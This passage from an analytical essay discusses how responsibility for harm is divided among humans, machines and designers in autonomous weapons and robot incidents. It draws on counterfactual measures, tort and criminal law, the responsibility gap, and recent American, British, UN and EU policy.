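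The shares become unequal when one participant had a better chance of preventing the harm. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example in which two automated vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first vehicle 20% of the time and the second 60%. To find what each vehicle added to a group, Mu and Najib assume that any vehicle not yet in the group does its best to avoid a crash.

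| Vehicles that keep going | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
| Only the first | 60% |
| Only the second | 20% |
| Both | 100% |

The first vehicle's responsibility is ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64. The second's is ½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24. They add up to 0.88 because a crash would have had a 12% chance even if both had braked, and nobody is responsible for that 12%.

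The same numbers would apply to a wrongful attack in which neither the machine's own check nor the operator's veto was used, if the check would have stopped the attack 80% of the time and the veto 40% of the time. The machine's responsibility would be 0.64 and the operator's 0.24. On this measure, a designer who gives the operator a slow or unreliable stop button also lowers the operator's responsibility, which seems right.

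### Counterfactuals in human-machine teams

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that dividing responsibility by contribution may put more of the blame on whoever does more of the work. They instead compare what happened with what a person working alone would have decided. Their system handles the cases it is confident about and hands the rest to a person. They hold the person responsible for an error if the AI handed over the case and the person would have made the same error alone. Otherwise, they hold the AI and whoever designed the rule for handing over cases responsible.

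This method usefully includes the designer, whom the measures for one operator and one machine leave out. But it is harsh on an operator asked about a case that no person could have judged correctly. It also does not clearly cover someone who would have been right alone but was consulted and then misled by the machine's wrong answer, as many participants were by the random robot in the missile experiments.

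In a long engagement, one different decision changes all the later ones. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at the tenth step. They attribute about 46% of the override's effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% to the change in the patient's condition. An operator's missed override in combat could similarly matter mainly because of what the machine would have done next.

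The 82% comes from a simulator whose rules the researchers knew. Triantafyllou and colleagues stress that observations alone cannot establish a counterfactual without further assumptions. Suppose exercises show that half of all attacks go wrong, whether or not the operator overrides the machine. Overriding may never change the result, or it may always change it, rescuing every attack that would have gone wrong and spoiling every one that would have gone right. Both explanations fit the records, but they imply opposite answers to whether an override changed the result of a particular attack.

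People who judge these cases informally apply different standards to the human and the AI. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The journeys came in pairs with the same events, and the maps were mirrored to hide this from participants. In each pair, the human could have arrived on time in only one journey, by making a different choice about who should drive. Participants' judgements of the human depended on what would have happened otherwise, while a simpler model, based on how much the AI had actually contributed, accounted for their judgements of the AI. An operator who did very little could therefore be blamed for what they might have done.

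The human may also get more blame just for having a machine as a partner. In four studies with 1,801 participants, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a harmful mistake when their teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The effect held even when participants imagined themselves in the human's place.

### The records an investigator needs

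All these methods depend on facts that somebody has to save at the time, and each missing record defeats a different calculation.

| Record | What it is for | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator saw and measured | The person's own estimate and the combined one | Neither of Douer and Meyer's single-event measures works |
| The machine's recommendation and confidence | The machine's estimate | Nobody can calculate the person's share of the judgement, or tell whether they followed the machine |
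| Times of displays, commands and launch, on one clock | The order of causes, and whether there was time to act | The operator's degree may be 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Actions available to the operator | The alternatives to compare | There is no best action for judging reasonableness, and no "otherwise" for the counterfactual |
| Overrides, including any that failed | Whether the operator tried to stop the attack | A veto lost to jamming looks like silence |
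| Software version and settings | A replay of what the machine would have done | Nobody can tell whether it would have fired anyway, so the degree and the Shapley value are both guesses |

Losing the first record can reverse the verdict. Without the heat reading, only the machine's 72% is left, and the operator's refusal looks like a serious mistake. The record also has to show what was on the screen when the operator decided, because an investigator who already knows what the object was will find it hard to ignore that knowledge.

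To reconstruct the machine's estimate, investigators need its confidence score, how often that version of the software makes each kind of mistake, and how common targets were in the area. If 2% of the objects had been targets instead of 20%, the same label from the same machine would have implied a 17% probability that the object was a target, rather than 72%.

The software version lets investigators rerun the machine with the same inputs but a different command from the operator. This works well for the first moments after the change, but later the enemy would also have reacted differently, and no log contains that reaction.

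*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software that writes programs, argues that a checker not assigned to look for a certain error should not be held responsible for it just because they could have caught it. Investigators therefore need the list of duties as well as the log. The paper also reports that one automated method for finding the responsible agent in a failed task was right only 53.5% of the time on its test set. Later methods may do better, but software with that record could suggest where to look in a log and should not decide who caused a death.

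Investigators often have enough information to use one method but not another. For example, the inquiry into the Tornado found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, which is enough to call the launch a cause with a degree of 1. Calculating how reasonable the launch was would also require the probability that an object with that track and no IFF reply was a missile. That probability depends on how often Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles and how many of each were in the air that night.

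## Who answers for the result

In the example of the heat reading and the refused target, 79% of the judgement came from the operator's own evidence. No court would assign the operator 79% of the blame on that basis. The refusal caused the miss, but it was the best decision available, so the operator did nothing wrong. Blame depends on a person's duties, on what they knew or should have known, and on what they could have done instead. Causal measures help only with the last of these.

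### Damages, guilt and the duty to check

Civil courts come closest to working with percentages. Under *comparative fault*, a court divides the cost of an injury according to how much each party was at fault. If a piece flies off a fighting robot and causes €100,000 of harm to a spectator who has climbed over the barrier, the court might put 20% of the fault on the spectator, 10% on the pilot, 30% on the organiser and 40% on the maker. The spectator then bears €20,000, and the others owe €80,000 between them. Some legal systems make each party pay only its own share, so the spectator cannot collect the maker's €40,000 if the maker is bankrupt. Others let the spectator collect the full €80,000 from any one of the three, who must then recover what they can from the other two.

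The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often consult, bases these percentages of fault on two considerations rather than a causal formula. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including their awareness of the danger, and the second is how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. A measure like ResQu could help with the second at most. For example, a pilot who ordered every strike may have no fault if every strike was within the rules, while a technician who left one bolt loose may have most of the fault.

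Victims of war can rarely use this route. American law, for instance, excludes claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime.

In criminal law, if one soldier orders a murder, a second drives the killer to the scene and a third shoots, all three can be guilty of the whole crime, much as Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can add up to 200%. The court considers each person's state of mind separately, and most crimes before the International Criminal Court require intent and knowledge. A reviewer who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack civilians, even if nobody else influenced the decision, but a commander who approves the attack knowing that it is a school does intend to, even if a machine proposed it and nine other people approved it first.

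The law of war also requires precautions. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Someone must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. This duty matters for as long as anyone can still stop the weapon.

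Having contributed little to the result is no defence for neglecting such a duty. If a check finds an error once in 1,000 targets, skipping it will usually make no difference, but the analyst has still failed to do something feasible. Time pressure is a better defence, since an analyst cannot complete a ten-minute check in 86 seconds. That defence is much weaker for a commander whose own plan left only 86 seconds when the targets were buildings that would still be there the next day.

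### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that with certain machines there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerns machines that keep learning while people use them. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Taken together, their reasoning goes like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
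2. A person can fairly answer for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
3. Nobody can adequately predict or control a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets.
4. The weapon cannot answer for itself, because punishing it would make no sense.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for some of the deaths, and armies should not use such weapons.

Matthias supplies the second and third steps. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Sparrow supplies the first and fourth steps and considers each possible culprit. He argues that programmers who warned the army about the risk should not answer for its decision to go ahead, and that a commander should not answer for a choice the weapon made.

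The second step is the weakest, because a person can predict a rate without predicting the individual case. Suppose trials show that a weapon attacks a civilian vehicle in 2% of engagements. A commander who orders 200 engagements should expect about four such attacks, and the chance of having none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. The commander doesn't know which vehicles the weapon will hit, but drunk drivers are held responsible without knowing whom they will hit. If nobody has run trials, the commander can be held responsible for using an untested weapon.

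Developers can also be held responsible for faults they hid or should have found, and officials for approving a weapon on weak evidence. A state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, and may owe compensation for violations of the law of war even if no court convicts an individual.

A defender of the gap can reply that answering for a risk differs from answering for a killing. If the trials were thorough and the risk was reasonable, but the weapon still killed a child through an error nobody could have foreseen, then perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same is true when a well-made shell has a faulty fuse, and few people conclude that armies must give up shells. Sparrow's argument works only if the weapon's choice differs in kind from a malfunction. That may be true of some future machine, but it is a strained description of software that compares a camera image with a list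 of object types, as the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly did.

Criminal law has a narrower gap that is harder to dismiss. A commander who carelessly deploys a bad weapon usually lacks the intent that most war crimes require. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known their subordinates were committing. But a machine cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime to prevent. National military law can still punish the commander for neglecting a duty, a lesser charge than a war crime.

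Weapons that keep learning in the field would widen the gap. The 2% in the example comes from trials, and it is of little use to the commander once the weapon has changed itself. Homeland Security News Wire describes such a weapon mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one. Responsibility is then spread across the commander who authorised it, the operator who activated it, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. The article proposes limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, constant monitoring, and a reliable way to switch them off. Each of these would help by giving a particular person a duty they could fail to meet. The article also acknowledges that the drones reported from Ukraine in 2026 were not known to be learning as they fought.

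### The moral crumple zone

One person may also get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is Air France Flight 447, where much of the criticism fell on pilots who had to take over suddenly from automation that had given them little practice at flying by hand.

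In real cases, fault is often shared. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. American crash investigators found that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had neglected a duty she could have fulfilled, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But her employer had assigned her to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, a task people do badly, and only she faced criminal punishment.

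As Elish would predict, the managers in the cheese factory blamed a worker for obeying an alarm that was almost always right. The Patriot inquiries mostly avoided this because they also examined the classification criteria, the training and the missing radio equipment.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". The official was right that software cannot bear responsibility, but did not mention the people who wrote it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) limits what those people can do later by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason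 to want this in a war, but it means that a maker who discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the government, and officials then have to answer for what they do with the warning.

A low ResQu share can protect an operator from unfair blame. If the share was close to zero because the operator saw only the machine's label, investigators have reason to look at whoever designed the job that way.

### A low figure as an excuse

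The same figure can also be used to excuse someone who deserves blame. The operator who approved 297 of 300 labelled targets had an average share of 3%. Suppose one of the 297 was a clearly marked ambulance, visible on the operator's screen. The attack needed approval, so a refusal would have saved the people inside. The 3% measures how predictable the operator usually was. That predictability does not excuse approving the attack, and may even be part of the accusation.

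An officer can also be responsible for a decision that anyone could have predicted. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

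If a leader always fires when all the reports agree, an outsider who knows the reports can predict the decision, and the leader's ResQu share is close to zero. Ramos' claim of responsibility still makes sense, because it was his job to weigh the reports and he had the authority to wait. He took responsibility as commander, which doesn't mean he was careless or deserved blame.

If a low share excused people, an army could protect its officers by making them less useful. A commander could push an operator's share close to zero by buying a much better machine, which may save lives, or by taking away the operator's video. In both cases the commander chose the arrangement and should answer for it, including for deploying the weapon at all if it should not have been deployed.

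Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a "moral buffer" when machines take part in lethal decisions. The term usually means that people feel less responsible for harm when a machine stands between them and the result. If a person's share of control were officially put at less than 10 percent, they would probably feel even less responsible.

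### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and many governments want *meaningful human control* over weapons, but they disagree about what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it. The system includes the weapon, the people and the procedures. A drone that has locked on to a truck carrying shells fails this condition if soldiers replace the shells with wounded people and nothing in the system can react to the change.

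The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions trace back to at least one of the people who designed it or use it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking doesn't require a human in the loop. A fully automatic weapon that reliably spared ambulances would respond to one important human reason, even though the operator's ResQu share would be zero. An operator who decides each attack by tossing a coin has a ResQu share of 100% but responds to no reasons. The average weight of the operator's commands is also a poor measure of tracking, because a person can steer the whole way and still end up at the wrong building.

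An army could test more closely whether the whole system responds to a reason to hold fire, such as the presence of wounded people. It could stage 100 pairs of mock attacks on identical trucks, with shells in one truck of each pair and wounded people in the other. If the system attacks the shells and spares the wounded in 70 pairs, it responds to that reason 70% of the time. That figure is useful, but it covers only one reason, and nobody can list every reason that might matter in a war. Somebody also has to decide whose reasons are relevant. A commander may want a depot destroyed tonight, while the law requires a delay until the workers leave.

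Tracing is even less like a share. One person who understands the whole weapon may be enough to satisfy it, but ten people who each understand a tenth may not be, however much influence they have together. Logs can show who gave which command, but not whether that person understood the weapon. To test understanding before deployment, examiners could, for example, show a commander 20 unfamiliar scenes and ask how the weapon would behave in each. Someone who gets 19 right has a much better claim to understand it than someone who gets 11. Even a perfect score would not show that the commander accepts being answerable for the results.

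### American policy

Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomy in American weapons since November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, picks and attacks targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 (Emmons, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*, 2023). Weapons must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the people who authorise or operate them must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

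The official who spoke to NOTUS also claimed that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. That is hard to accept given the directive's definition, unless "in the loop" includes switching the weapon on.

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the last confirmed version. The memorandum calls for systems that people can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify how quickly a person must be able to act, or whether they must be able to act before the weapon hits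 something.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

Some members of Congress wanted to put the existing phrase into law and spell out what it requires. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses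 in one place. These records would supply much of the information needed by the methods for judging a single attack. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would survive.

The Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a 30 November plan for a single command for unmanned systems, with initial operations by 1 October 2027. A fielding date puts pressure on whoever has to decide that the weapons aren't ready.

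### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" when weapons identify, select and attack targets. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026, and that a minister later suggested the human might be removed from the decision in exceptional circumstances. In June, Semafor relayed a Financial Times report that officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

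The policy's wording may need less revision than those reports suggest, since a government could argue that setting a mission's limits beforehand is the appropriate involvement in some contexts. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, repeated the phrase to Parliament after the UN talks in November. He added that human responsibility and accountability must remain when armed forces decide to use force. His answer leaves open whether a person must choose each target.

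The UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported the idea of such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

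On 21 November 2026, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. They will consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and whether it needs to change, and then recommend a legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported in 2021 that the members had reaffirmed principles from 2019 under which humans must always bear responsibility for the use of these weapons.

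None of these American, British or UN texts sets a numerical minimum for human control, such as a required percentage, a minimum review time or a test score that reviewers must reach. A minimum ResQu share would be a poor choice because an army could meet it by giving its operators a less accurate machine. Minimum review times or detection rates in exercises would be harder to meet that way, but they would have to differ between a missile battery and a bombing campaign.

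### Strict requirements or looser ones

The case for strict requirements rests partly on the limits of machines. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge this from behaviour and context, and he doubts that more data will let software do the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a statement that WFTV quotes, stresses that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet with a known path. Strict rules also make it easier to find someone who can answer for a death, because they require a named person to look at the target and decide.

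Militaries that want looser rules mostly cite speed, jamming and competition. NDTV quotes the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which says the pace of future war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Pollard told Parliament that autonomous weapons can reduce the risk to troops and operate where the enemy denies access. The official in the Financial Times report said that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop".

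Speed is a good argument for automatic missile defence but a poor one for automatic attacks on buildings. Ramos makes a similar distinction. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, and objects to them mainly in close ground combat.

Jamming is a serious reason to let a drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen, but a weaker reason to let it choose a new target, because jamming can also mislead the drone. In May 2026, a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, and TecnoAndroid mentions Russian jamming of the drone's autonomous systems as one possible explanation.

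The argument from competition is the hardest to assess. An army that accepts more mistakes can attack faster, but its mistakes waste munitions, kill its own troops and turn civilians against it. Whether it gains overall depends on error rates that no government publishes. An adversary's carelessness also doesn't change everyone else's legal obligations.

### When a fighting robot injures someone

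In civilian robot fights, more than one person can be at fault for the same injury. A pilot may be negligent for striking after the bell or while a technician is in the ring, and an organiser for using a weak barrier, skipping an inspection or providing no emergency stop. People who agree to take part, like the influencer whom REK put in a cage with its robots, usually accept the ordinary risks, but their consent seldom covers a blow after the referee has stopped the fight.

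The maker's liability depends largely on whether the robot was defective. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

The main change for robots is that software now expressly counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately. The developer of a balance controller can therefore be liable even if another company built the body. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Makers can also be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one that the robot needed to be safe, as long as updates remain under their control. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

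The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim involving complicated software. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume one if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm. That presumption could well apply if a robot hanging from a crane suddenly thrashed and hurt someone, as REK's robot might have done in 2025. Makers can rebut the presumption, and in most circumstances they can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

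A pilot's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. In the earlier example, the maker of a defective robot would owe the spectator the whole €80,000, and could then try to recover part of it from the pilot and the organiser under national law. The spectator's own fault can still reduce the total. The directive does not cover damage to the defective robot or to property used only for work, so a professional team with a wrecked robot would have to rely on its contract.

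A team that rewrites a robot's software may take on the maker's duties. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and supplies it to others or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If URKL held a tournament in Europe under these rules, a team that replaced the T800's balance controller could be liable to an injured spectator as a manufacturer, even if its pilot did nothing wrong.
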